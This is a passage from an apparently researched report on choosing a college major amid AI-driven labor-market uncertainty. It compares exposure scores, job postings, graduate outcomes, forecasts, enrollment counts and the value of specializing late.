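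Studies of the firms that adopt AI disagree too. According to Steele and Cruz, one found that firms spending the most on AI tools increased their staff by 10.2 percent over two years, largely in entry-level roles. These firms spent only about $33 per employee each month, so the tools probably didn't cause that much growth. Firms that were already expanding may have bought more of them. Frank and colleagues describe another study, which found that junior employment fell at firms that advertised jobs for putting AI into use, relative to firms that didn't. Firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms, which is a problem for both results.

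### Graduates by the exposure of their major

Students choosing a field need exposure scores tested by degree rather than by occupation. Orr and colleagues score each major using only the jobs its graduates held before ChatGPT, so later changes in hiring can't affect the score. They compare outcomes such as employment, earnings, time to the first job and job changes at fixed points after graduation. They also separate majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed jobs from majors whose graduates have less exposed alternatives. If those alternatives protect graduates, two majors with the same average score could carry different risks.

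The Economist compared fields of study using surveys in which US universities ask new graduates whether they have found work. Between 2022 and 2024, the rate of full-time employment fell by 1.5 percentage points in the fifth of fields least exposed to AI, which includes education, philosophy and civil engineering. Graduates in the most exposed fields, such as computer science, did much worse. However, technology companies also cut jobs in these years, which would have hurt computing graduates even without AI.

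Frank and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with tasks AI can do got their first job slightly faster and earned slightly more, which seems to contradict The Economist's result. They scored millions of course syllabi for this overlap and linked the scores to graduates' LinkedIn profiles. The two results can both be true because The Economist compared one field with another, while Frank and colleagues compared graduates within the same broad field. For example, computing graduates as a group could do badly while those from programs with more coding and data analysis did better than other computing graduates.

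The advantage was very small, about 2 percent of a standard deviation in search time. The syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, the salaries are estimates, and better students may choose more technical programs. The result is a reason not to avoid coding or writing courses just because AI can do some of the work, but it is weak evidence that these courses protect students.

### How quickly the scores age

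The theoretical scores behind the BLS categories are based on AI capabilities no later than mid-2023. They were three years out of date when BLS published the table, and they will be seven years out of date by the time a student who starts college in fall 2026 graduates on schedule. The observed scores are newer but partly have the same problem, because Anthropic's method scores a task as zero if GPT-4 rated it as not exposed in 2023, even if people have since started using Claude for it.

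Rerunning the method with newer models is not enough to update the ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat Eloundou and colleagues' method with three newer models. The average exposure rating from one model was 3.6 times that from another. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work, where personal judgment matters and a task list captures less of what people do.

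Newer exposure ratings aren't always higher. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) found that fewer tasks now depend on extra software, because current AI can browse the web and use digital tools by itself. But the raters also saw information about working conditions, such as whether a task has to be done in person, and they classed more tasks as not exposed.

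Tests of finished work avoid some of these problems because they record what AI has done, not what a rater thinks it could do. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That increase took thirteen months, less than a third of the time it takes to earn a bachelor's degree.

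The index still can't be read as a share of jobs. Freelance projects are defined by a brief and finished when a file is delivered, but employees also work out what clients need, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for mistakes. The projects look more like the work firms give beginners, so rapid gains on the index are a stronger warning for entry-level jobs than for more senior ones.

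## Job postings, graduate outcomes, enrollment counts and forecasting panels as signals

No signal that students can look up today reliably predicts the job market in a particular field four years ahead. Job ads and surveys of recent graduates cover single fields, but they describe the present or the past. Forecasting panels look far enough ahead but mostly predict national totals. Enrollment counts come closest because they show years in advance roughly how many people will graduate, but they don't show how many of those graduates employers will want.

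### Job postings

The job site Indeed publishes an index of its US job ads that covers 55 sectors and is set to 100 on February 1, 2020. It comes out weekly, so it is much more current than government counts of jobs by occupation. Poleg, in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, notes that it measures posting activity, not jobs or vacancies across every hiring channel. Large law firms, for example, hire most beginners through summer programs.

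Software job postings have had the biggest boom and bust of any sector, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). In 2022, they were at more than twice their pre-pandemic level. FRED's index *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, which sets the pre-pandemic level at 100, had fallen to 66 by February 7, 2025 and was at 72 on May 1, 2026. A student who chose computer science during the boom and graduated in spring 2026 therefore found about two-thirds fewer postings than there were at the time of that choice.

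Software job ads have partly recovered, but mostly for experienced people. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group, reports that software ads rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while all ads fell 7 percent. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37 percent (some ads were both). Software ads were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level in June, and they remained much weaker than ads overall in mid-August.

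The link between job ads and AI exposure has also reversed. Between May 2022 and May 2026, ads fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year of that period those occupations generally recovered most. Part of that recovery would be expected after a deep fall, regardless of AI. A student who used the earlier pattern in 2025 to predict the following year would have got the direction wrong.

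Controls also weaken the first pattern. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) used job ads from Lightcast, a labor-market data company, and found no statistically significant drop in ads for exposed occupations as generative AI spread. Yet the average US worker they surveyed put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent. Students who ask people in a profession about its future may therefore hear more alarm than the ads justify, although workers could be noticing changes before employers act on them.

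Even specialists in these data rarely forecast more than a year ahead. CIO Dive reported in late 2025 that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, expected weak technology hiring to continue in 2026. Software ads then rose 7 percent between early December and May. Ads for data and analytics jobs had fallen 13 percent in a year, just as students were moving into data science. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2025) forecasts national unemployment and job openings for the next year. Job ads are most useful to people who are about to apply for work or considering a one-year master's degree.

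### Outcomes of recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes unemployment and underemployment rates for graduates aged 22 to 27. A graduate is underemployed if fewer than half of the people in their occupation say the job requires a bachelor's degree. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.2 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, the lowest rate in more than a year, and 42.5 percent were underemployed, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

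The figures by major come out once a year, and the latest, from February 2026, describe 2024. The table takes them secondhand from CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates*, Ngo's (2026) *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, and SDSU's *The best college degrees to avoid being underemployed*. The nursing unemployment rate comes from National University's *Ranking The Best College Degrees for Employment in 2026*, which may use older data. The last column multiplies the share who have work by the share of those workers whose jobs need a degree.

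| Major | Unemployed | Underemployed | In a job that needs a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19% | about 75% |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | under 20% | at least 74% |
| Nursing | 1.4% | 12.8% | about 86% |
| All majors | 5.6% | 42% | about 55% |

News stories focused on computing's high unemployment, shown in the first column. In the last column, computing graduates were still far ahead of the average. They were more likely to be unemployed, but those with jobs were much more likely to be using their degree. SDSU also lists engineering among the fields with the lowest underemployment.

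Unemployment rates by major have wide margins of error. The 2023 rate for computer engineering was 7.5 percent, but Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* gives a range of 4 to 11 percent for the true rate. The rise to 7.8 percent in 2024 is therefore not by itself evidence of a real increase. The combined rate for six computing majors is steadier, and it rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023. Combining years also reduces the error but makes the data older. Morris, of Georgetown's center on education and work, pools 2021 to 2023 and finds that nursing has low unemployment and high pay.

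The age of the data is the bigger problem for someone choosing a field. Most people who were 22 to 27 in 2024 started college between about 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. A student who read the February 2026 figures and started that fall will graduate in 2030, six years after the survey. The New York Fed also shows only the latest year for each major, so a reader can't tell whether a rate is rising or falling. This encourages students to base their expectations on past conditions.

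Graduate outcomes also reflect the state of the economy, not only the prospects of a field. EPI attributes young graduates' difficulties mainly to low hiring across all industries, which would hurt nearly every major for a time. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an AI effect in summer 2026, when many graduates were seeking work. They found no jump in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. These national rates could still hide a decline in a few fields, such as the decline in payroll records for young workers in exposed jobs.

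### Forecasting panels

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is the closest thing to a public forecast of AI's effect on particular occupations. Anyone can make predictions on the site, which scores them for accuracy and publishes a median weighted toward recent predictions. The table shows its forecasts, as of December 5, 2026, for the change in US employment since 2025. Forecasters see a 50 percent chance that the result will fall inside the range in brackets. The last column gives the BLS projections for 2025–35.

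| Occupation | By 2030 | By 2035 | BLS, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −7% (−22% to +5%) | −10% (−32% to +5%) | +10% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% (−9% to +7%) | −5% (−19% to +8%) | +2.9% (all legal jobs) |
| Engineers | +4% (−5% to +16%) | +5% (−8% to +23%) | +6.8% (includes architects) |
| Registered nurses | +8% (0% to +18%) | +12% (+1% to +29%) | about +6% |

Metaculus and BLS disagree about the direction of change for developers, largely because BLS assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace. On Metaculus, between 32 and 61 people forecast each occupation for 2030 or 2035. Metaculus says its predictions have been well calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. But these questions look further ahead than its usual ones, and nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet.

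The forecasts have also changed quickly. In the first round, Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put the average decline by 2035 at 17.2 percent for the three most vulnerable groups: software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives. By December 2026, the average for the same groups was 9.6 percent. Forecasters should revise their views when they learn something, but a student who chose a field based on the first number would have relied on a decline nearly twice as large as forecasters now expect.

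The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for economic forecasts under each. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Under that scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent by 2030.

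The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve, so better information about AI would leave much of the uncertainty in place. The panel may still have been too cautious about AI's progress. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of all one-day freelance software jobs by 2030, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider mix of freelance projects, is already not far below half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and top forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks.

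The panel covers the right years for a student who started in 2026, but it forecasts only broad occupational groups. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the forecasts show clerks as most at risk in the near term and health professionals among the most resilient. BLS projections already give students roughly the same ranking.

### Asking a language model

Many students will ask a chatbot which field to choose. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can forecast job ads in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*. They gave three models the Indeed job postings index for 2020 to 2023 and asked them to forecast 2024 and 2025, which came after the models' training data ended. They compared the forecasts with a moving average, which assumes that every future value will equal the mean of the latest three. The table shows the typical error in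 index points (root mean squared error) when the models were prompted directly for a forecast.

| Forecast | Moving average | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 39 | 29 | 29 |
| Quarterly | 23 | 35 | 41 |

The language models' forecasts were more accurate than averages of recent data on yearly data but less accurate on quarterly data, probably because of the boom in job ads. In 2023, a three-year average still included the peak, so it predicted far too many ads, whereas an average of the latest three quarters already reflected the fall. The models may have done better on yearly data only because they predicted that the boom would fade.

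Prompt wording strongly affected the forecasts. When Osborn and colleagues asked for growth multipliers instead of values, some forecasts became extremely large. Telling a model to answer as a human resources manager gave much smaller yearly errors than telling it to answer as an AI researcher. Students who word the same question differently could therefore get different advice.

The models in this test are old, and current ones may do much better. But researchers can only test a model fairly on events after its training data ends, so nobody will know how well today's models forecast the 2030 job market until 2030.

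### Enrollment counts

The number of graduates is easier to forecast than the number of jobs, because the students are already in school. Four years ahead,

graduates ≈ first-year students × share who finish + students who switch in − students who switch out

The National Student Clearinghouse publishes preliminary enrollment counts each fall and final ones in January. A student who started in fall 2026 could therefore see the size of the classes that will graduate through 2029. The count for the student's own class came out a few months later, in time for anyone who declares a major in the second year. This is an advantage over every other signal here, although the count combines all four years unless colleges report first-year students separately.

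Supply forecasts have also been more accurate than demand forecasts, as GMENAC's were for physicians. Counting current students avoids having to guess the number of future entrants, a guess that made the 2000 nursing forecast wrong.

Suppose an occupation has a million workers and 5 percent leave each year, roughly the rate that BLS openings imply for software developers. About 50,000 graduates a year now look for work in it, but the newest entering class is 30 percent smaller, so 35,000 will look in 2030. Demand follows the Metaculus range for developers, with the change spread evenly over the five years from 2025. Annual openings then equal the number of workers who leave plus the change in the number of jobs that year.

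| Change in jobs by 2030 | Openings a year | Openings per 100 graduates, old class size | Openings per 100 graduates, smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22% | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| −7% | 34,250 | 69 | 98 |
| +5% | 61,250 | 123 | 175 |

In the middle case, the smaller class raises the number of openings from about two for every three graduates to nearly one each. In the worst case, it makes no difference, because employers can shrink the workforce by not replacing people who leave. A 22 percent fall in employment over five years leaves almost no openings for beginners, and forecasters give a one-in-four chance of something worse. Experienced workers will also compete for the openings, so even the middle case is too hopeful for new graduates.

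Career guidance seldom compares the supply of graduates with demand, partly because majors match loosely to occupations. Nursing is an exception, since more than 75 percent of young nursing graduates work as nurses, according to NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?*. Guidance for nurses could already make this comparison. Another reason is that BLS doesn't project supply, and the colleges that advise students have little interest in telling them that a program has too many students.

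Students who act on such comparisons could make them wrong, as with any forecast. But if the comparisons were updated yearly, the next count would include the new entrants three or four years before they graduated. Metaculus expects AI to affect the total number of degrees only after 2030, because current students are already enrolled. The change will come sooner in individual fields such as computing, where smaller classes will start to graduate before then.

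### Markets in occupational incomes

In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller argued that people should be able to trade claims on the incomes of large groups, including occupations. The prices of these claims would provide a forecast on which traders had risked money. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), he added livelihood insurance, which would pay out when average income in a person's occupation fell. Because the payout would depend on the group's income, nobody could increase it by working less.

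Prices in such a market would be forecasts. Suppose a contract pays the starting salary of graduates in a field four years from now. In the cobweb example, higher demand has just raised pay from $60,000 to $78,000. If the contract also traded at $78,000, anyone who foresaw the coming glut could profit by selling it, and that selling would push the price down. If students also used the price to choose a field, it should settle near the $70,000 equilibrium (ignoring interest and payment for risk). Muth's argument about speculators would then apply to degrees too.

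Students could also judge the risk of a fall in pay from the price of insurance against it. If there were a one-in-ten chance that demand would fall back and pay would drop to $52,000, insuring one year's pay at $70,000 would cost about $1,800 before the insurer's expenses. A rising premium would be a sign that the risk had grown. Employers would be natural sellers of this insurance because they gain when pay falls.

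The contract would have to count graduates without work as earning zero. Payroll records show fewer young workers in AI-exposed jobs but no matching fall in their base pay, so insurance that covered only the pay of people with jobs would have paid them nothing. Finding enough traders would be harder than defining the contract. Futures on house prices, which Shiller helped to launch in 2006, attracted little trading, and no exchange offers a similar contract for occupations.

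Purdue University put a price on each field through a program that paid for students' education in return for a share of their later income, with the share depending on their major. It suspended the program in 2022. Lenders set terms like these largely from what earlier graduates earned, so the terms have the same delay as the outcome data.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Lead time | Detail | Record | Main weakness |
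|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Months | Sector, sometimes seniority | Software ads fell by about two-thirds from the 2022 boom to May 2026 | Describe today's hiring, mostly of experienced people |
| Outcomes by major | None, since the data are over a year old | Single majors | Computing unemployment rose by about half between 2022 and 2023 | Small samples of people who chose years ago |
| Enrollment counts | One to four years | Single majors | Supply forecasts have often been close | Leave out demand and experienced competitors |
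| Metaculus | Up to nine years | 15 occupations | Too early to score | Wide ranges that move within months |
| Expert panels | 2030 and 2050 | National totals and broad groups | Underestimated AI progress on benchmarks | Too coarse for choosing a field |
| Language models | One to two years tested | Sectors | Beat a moving average on yearly data, lost on quarterly | Sensitive to wording, and only older models tested |
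| BLS projections | Ten years | About 800 occupations | Closer than the constant-share benchmark for 57% of occupations | Usually expect too little change |
| Income-linked markets | As long as the contract lasts | Any occupation with a reliable income index | None | Nobody trades them |

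## What a wrong choice costs and how later specialization reduces it

No forecast reliably shows which field will pay well in four years, so students also need to know how much they would lose by choosing badly. Students who can change fields easily lose little from a wrong forecast and gain little from a right one, so a good forecast matters more when a choice is hard to reverse.

### Two fields and a later switch

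Suppose field A will pay $80,000 a year if demand holds up and $50,000 if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. Field B will pay $62,000 either way. A student who has to commit today and cares only about average pay should choose A, which averages $65,000. A student who could wait for the outcome would choose A if demand held up and B if it didn't, for an average of $71,000. The extra $6,000 a year is the option value, the expected gain from deciding after learning more. It is also the most any forecast could be worth to the student who has to commit today.

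Most students are somewhere in between. They can start in A and move to B if demand for A falls, but they will earn less in B than people who trained for it from the start.

| Pay lost by switching late | Average pay without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | How often a forecast must be right to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $71,000 | $0 | Never useful |
| $4,000 | $69,000 | $2,000 | More than 82% of the time |
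| $8,000 | $67,000 | $4,000 | More than 69% |
| $12,000 or more | $65,000 | $6,000 | More than 60% |

A forecast has value only if it changes the student's choice, which explains the last column. A weak warning about A doesn't justify giving up the chance of $80,000. BLS has correctly identified the faster-growing occupations between 52 and 67 percent of the time. In this example, even 67 percent accuracy would help only students who would lose about $9,000 or more by switching.

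Students can also study both fields for a while and specialize later, which leaves less time for the field they choose. If this lowers their pay by s, they average $71,000 − s. If they start in A and switch when necessary, at a cost of c, they average $71,000 − c/2, because they need to switch only half the time. Specializing late is better when s is less than half of c, but only if the outcome becomes clear before the student specializes. Someone who declares a major at the end of the second year still has to guess what will happen over the next two years.

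### Starting work in a boom or a bust

Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, measured the cost of entering a field at the wrong moment by following French managers and professionals who took their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001, during the dot-com boom. The share of these newcomers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17 to 31 percent in the boom, then fell back to 19 percent. Those who started in technology earned about 5 percent more at first than similar people who started elsewhere, but 6 percent less by 2015. Over fifteen years, they earned 4 percent less in total, a loss of about €18,000 in present value.

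Hombert and Matray tested whether the loss arose because the boom drew in weaker workers or because demand stayed low after the crash. People who started in technology in 1994–96, before the boom could have attracted them, also ended up 6 percent behind, so weak recruits don't explain the loss. Those who started in 2003–05, after the crash, were slightly behind at first but soon caught up, so low demand doesn't explain it either.

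The best remaining explanation is that people who worked in technology during the boom learned skills that soon went out of date. Only those in scientific and technical jobs fell behind, and they fell further behind at firms with a larger share of technical staff. Layoffs explained almost none of the loss. A forecast of the crash would therefore have been little use to those who started in 1994–96, since they lost ground because the work changed so quickly. By 2003, newcomers to technology no longer faced this loss, so it was no longer a reason for students to avoid the field.

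Liu (2024), in *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off*, studied the same boom in Sweden, but by field of study, comparing IT graduates with other graduates of the same year, high school and college who had similar grades at the end of ninth grade. IT graduates from the classes of 1998–2001 started roughly 11 to 16 percent ahead, while some of those who graduated in 2002–04 started as much as 11 percent behind. About 60 percent of the IT graduates of 2000 found their first job in the IT sector, but only about 20 percent of the 2003 graduates did.

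The pay gap between the boom and bust classes was about 24 percent at its widest and shrank to about 6 percent after ten years. If the gap closed evenly, the bust classes lost about a year and a half of pay over the decade compared with the boom classes. Many of their members recovered by moving into better-paid work outside IT. Ten years later, the bust classes were still 15 percentage points less likely than the boom classes to work in IT. Experienced IT workers mostly stayed in the industry and moved to lower-paying firms. The figures leave out people with very low annual earnings, so they probably understate the initial loss.

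An economy-wide recession usually lowers graduates' earnings less than a crash in their own industry. *Cashier or Consultant?*, which covers US classes from 1974 to 2011, found that graduating in a large recession lowered first-year earnings by about 10 percent on average, and by less in high-paying majors. Those majors gave less protection around the Great Recession, and they give none when the slump is in the industry that hires their graduates, as the Swedish case shows.

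Graduating when demand is high also has lasting effects. Abuin and Plotkin (2022) studied new Canadian graduates during an oil shock. When demand for graduates of a school and major rose by one standard deviation, their earnings rose by about 2.5 percent, and the gain grew while the shock lasted. Higher demand also led more students to drop out, probably because they could already find good jobs.

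### Choosing early in England and late in Scotland

Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, compared English and Scottish universities to test what students gain by choosing a field late. English students apply to study a particular subject while still in school. Scottish students usually enter a broad faculty, take several subjects for two years and then specialize.

In Malamud's model, every course adds skill in a subject and gives the student a rough idea of how well it suits them. If courses mainly provide skills, Scottish graduates should more often take work unrelated to their degree, because they have less specialized skill to lose. If courses mainly help students find out what suits them, English graduates should take unrelated work more often, because they chose with less information.

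Among people who graduated in 1980, those with Scottish degrees were about 6 percentage points less likely than those with English degrees to take work unrelated to their field. The Scottish rate was about 42 percent. Two further comparisons suggest that the timing of specialization was the reason. Malamud found no difference between Welsh and English students, who specialize equally early, or between English and Scottish graduate students, who apply for a specific course in both countries.

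Students in this study were learning about themselves, and a forecast of demand can't teach them that. Trying several subjects early would therefore be useful even if everyone knew which jobs would grow. Malamud's results don't show whether students who choose late are also better at avoiding declining fields.

Malamud (2007), in *Breadth vs. Depth*, found that graduates who moved into unrelated work earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and caught up within several years. Late specialization therefore raised pay mostly at the start of a career.

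*The Major Decision* reports the opposite pattern in raw data. Students who choose a major later are more likely to change fields once they start work. This may be because students who can choose when to specialize delay if they are unsure, whereas the Scottish system made everyone wait. The paper's model estimates that education loses only 10 percent of its value when a person moves to another field, but that a worker who changes fields also pays a large one-time cost. It also estimates that working in the field that suits them best accounts for up to 20 percent of well-matched workers' earnings. These estimates support trying several fields in college, before a change carries that one-time cost.

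### General and vocational education over a career

Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, used 1990s surveys from eleven countries to compare men with vocational education, which prepares people for particular jobs, and men with general education, which covers broad subjects. The estimates start at age 16, when men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points per decade of age. At that rate, men with a general education became more likely to have a job from about age 49, or 54 after controlling for literacy scores.

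The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are common. Physical wear doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which also appeared within German occupational groups after the researchers excluded physically demanding work. Men with a general education were more likely to receive training later in their careers, which may have helped them adapt. Among Austrian workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed, blue-collar workers did better than white-collar workers at finding new work when young, but worse after 50.

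The later employment gains from a general education don't make up for the early losses. On the simplest estimates, men with a vocational education would work about 1.1 years more than men with a general education before 49, and about 0.3 years less between 49 and 65. This comparison treats the whole starting gap as an effect of education, although the gap partly reflects which students choose each track. It also counts only employment, and assumes that today's young workers will follow the same employment pattern as the older men in the surveys. If AI makes job-specific skills go out of date sooner, the advantage could shift to men with a general education before 49.

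### How fast technical skills date

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job ads from 2007 and 2019 to measure how quickly skills change. For each occupation, they calculated

skill change = sum over all skills s of |share of ads asking for s in 2019 − share in 2007|

They then averaged these scores for each major, weighted by the jobs that its graduates aged 23 to 26 held.

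| Major | Skill change, 2007–19 |
|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 4.06 |
| Engineering | 3.52 |
| Business | 3.30 |
| Social sciences | 2.98 |
| English | 2.72 |
| Medical and health sciences | 2.52 |
| Education | 1.84 |

In 2019, 47 percent of ads for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007. About 16 percent of the 2007 ads in that group asked for a skill that had nearly or completely disappeared by 2019. Ads for senior technical jobs asked for new skills as often as ads for beginners did, so experienced workers had to keep up too.

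Deming and Noray's model describes a person's earnings in year t of a career as

earnings = w × [H + (t − 1)·a] × (1 − r)^(t−1)

where w is the field's pay rate, H is what the person learned in school, a is what they learn on the job each year, and r is the share of the work that is new each year. Suppose a technical field starts out paying 30 percent more than another, and people learn equally fast in both. If r is 2 percent in the slower field and 3 percent in the technical one, the advantage falls to 17 percent after ten years. If r is 4 percent in the technical field, it falls to 6 percent.

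Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that the earnings advantage of applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first ten years of work. The long-run payoff was still high, but a student who judges it by starting salaries alone will overestimate it.

Workers can adapt when a skill becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite research on Adobe Flash, a web animation tool that Apple announced it would no longer support. Demand for Flash skills quickly disappeared, but programmers' wages didn't suffer because they learned other tools. AI could be harder to adapt to if it takes over programming itself rather than replacing one tool.

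### The case against hedging

Students who specialize later gain flexibility but give up skills that employers would reward immediately. Liu cites studies showing that graduates of more specialized majors earn more early in their careers, and that this lead fades with experience. Early earnings are also worth more because people can save them or pay off loans sooner. Students who know what they like and are good at gain less from trying other subjects, and a long delay may not be possible in fields such as medicine.

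A hedge can also be useless if pay in both fields falls together. In the first example, suppose the same change that reduces pay in A to $50,000 also reduces pay in B to $48,000. A student who has kept B open then has no reason to switch. AI could reduce pay in many office jobs at once. Studying both computer science and statistics may therefore be a weaker hedge than it looks, since Light's scores placed both among the fields most exposed to AI. A hedge works better when the two fields depend on different skills, such as programming and hands-on care.

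General skills could also lose value or become harder to acquire. Light's ranking of exposed fields included English and the social sciences. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that earlier machines took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching harder work. Students now hand some of that harder work to AI. In the largest set of student conversations with Claude, students delegated creating and analyzing more than other kinds of thinking.

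The experiments Fan reviews give mixed results on whether this harms learning. In a trial with about 1,000 high school students, those who used a GPT-4 tutor solved 48 percent more practice problems but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. In another trial, access to an assistant raised scores on tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. A broad degree will therefore protect students only if they do enough of the thinking themselves to learn the material.

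### Career advice built on averaged AI projections

Steele and Cruz turned AI exposure scores into advice for people choosing careers. They averaged five sets of scores and sorted 863 occupations into four groups by whether their pay and exposure were above or below the median. Healthcare practice, which includes medicine and nursing, had the most occupations with high pay and low exposure. Jobs that usually need an associate degree or similar training, such as plumbing and dental hygiene, also did well. Most jobs in finance, computing, engineering and law combined high pay with high exposure. Steele and Cruz suggest these fields for people who are willing to adapt.

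Averaging helps if models measure the same thing and make different mistakes, but these five measure different things. One uses AI patents and ranks wastewater treatment operators as the most exposed occupation. Another, based on ratings of human abilities, ranks genetic counselors first. A third, from 2018, ranks mechanical drafters first. The average makes the advice less dependent on any one model, but it can't show which model is right.

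The fifth set is Steele and Cruz's own, based on how people used Claude and ChatGPT in mid-2025. They assumed that AI could do 80 percent of the tasks that people most often brought to Claude and 5 percent of the tasks that nobody brought to it, except where people mostly used Claude as a helper. These percentages are judgments, and AI has improved a lot since mid-2025. The pay figures are from 2022, so they can't show whether AI has already changed pay in these jobs.

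The median split, like the BLS categories, is relative, so it doesn't show how much of each job AI could do. Steele and Cruz describe the high-pay, low-exposure group as relatively secure, although none of the five models tested this.

The advice also leaves out what students lose by changing course. Nursing has low exposure and slowly changing skills, but most nursing graduates become nurses, and the degree is less useful in other work. Computing is riskier, but the Swedish graduates in Liu's study recovered most of their losses by moving into other occupations. Students who are unsure whether nursing would suit them could lose more by choosing it than its exposure score suggests. They could find out by working in a hospital for a summer before they enroll.
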